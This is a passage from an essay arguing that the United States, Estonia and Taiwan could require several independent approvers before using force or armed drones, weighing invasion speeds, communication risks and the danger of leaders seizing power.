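If the United States lost a war in Asia, Americans would almost certainly still have their own government. If Estonia or Taiwan lost to its larger neighbour, its people would probably come under an autocracy anyway, after a destructive war.

The United States meets nearly all the conditions. It has oceans on two sides, weak or friendly neighbours, many allies, its own satellites, and missile submarines that would survive a first strike. It also chooses most of its wars, so its approvers could reduce how often it fights. Its ships and bases in the western Pacific are more exposed and need automatic defences. Even so, requiring several approvals for offensive operations seems unlikely to raise the chance of defeat by anything like 80 percentage points. But the country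 lacks approvers whom the president can't dismiss, and Congress would have to create them.

Tallinn is only about 200 km from the Russian border. A drone flying at 185 km/h would cover that distance in 65 minutes, and a missile flying at 850 metres a second would take four. In wargames that RAND ran in 2014 and 2015, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours, which is enough time for dozens of votes. The approvers being dead, captured or out of contact is a greater danger than running out of time. Estonia could appoint more approvers than it needs and post some abroad, for example at its embassies in Helsinki and London. Estonians already sign official documents digitally, so approving the use of force by digital signature would be a familiar process.

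Estonia can't keep its attack drones overseas, because it would need them at home within hours. It could instead approve their use in advance against military vehicles in a zone along the border, and keep them locked for use anywhere else or against people. NATO's air defences and the allied troops stationed in the country would help to protect it during the delay in approving any other use. Estonia's history also gives it reason to worry about leaders seizing power. In March 1934 Konstantin Päts, the head of government, declared a state of emergency with the army's help, claiming that a popular veterans' movement was planning a revolt. He then ruled without a working parliament for years.

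Taiwan has the hardest choice. The strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and a missile travelling at 850 metres a second crosses it in two and a half minutes. No treaty obliges the United States to fight for Taiwan, and China could cut the undersea cables that connect the island to friendly countries. Taiwan therefore needs automatic interception, well-hidden weapons and several ways for approvers to communicate without those cables.

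An invasion fleet is much slower than a missile. At 20 knots it needs at least three and a half hours to cross the Taiwan Strait, after days or weeks of loading that satellites would probably see. The approvers could use that time to authorize attacks on particular landing ships if those ships passed a certain line. Limiting the attacks this way would protect the many civilian ships in the strait. Strikes on ports in China could still need fresh approval, but with a break-even point of only 13 points, Taiwan might reasonably authorize some of those in advance too.

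Taiwan's government kept the island under martial law from 1949 to 1987, which is a good reason to want approvers from outside the president's party. But China would try to recruit or blackmail any approver, and if each party had a veto, one compromised politician could block the island's defence. If the rule instead required approval from any three of five people, drawn from different parties and the courts, China would need to control three of them to block a response.

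Taiwan could apply its strictest rule to armed drones in Taipei. Enemy soldiers might reach the city by helicopter within about an hour, and human troops would have to fight them while the approvers confirmed that the attack was real.
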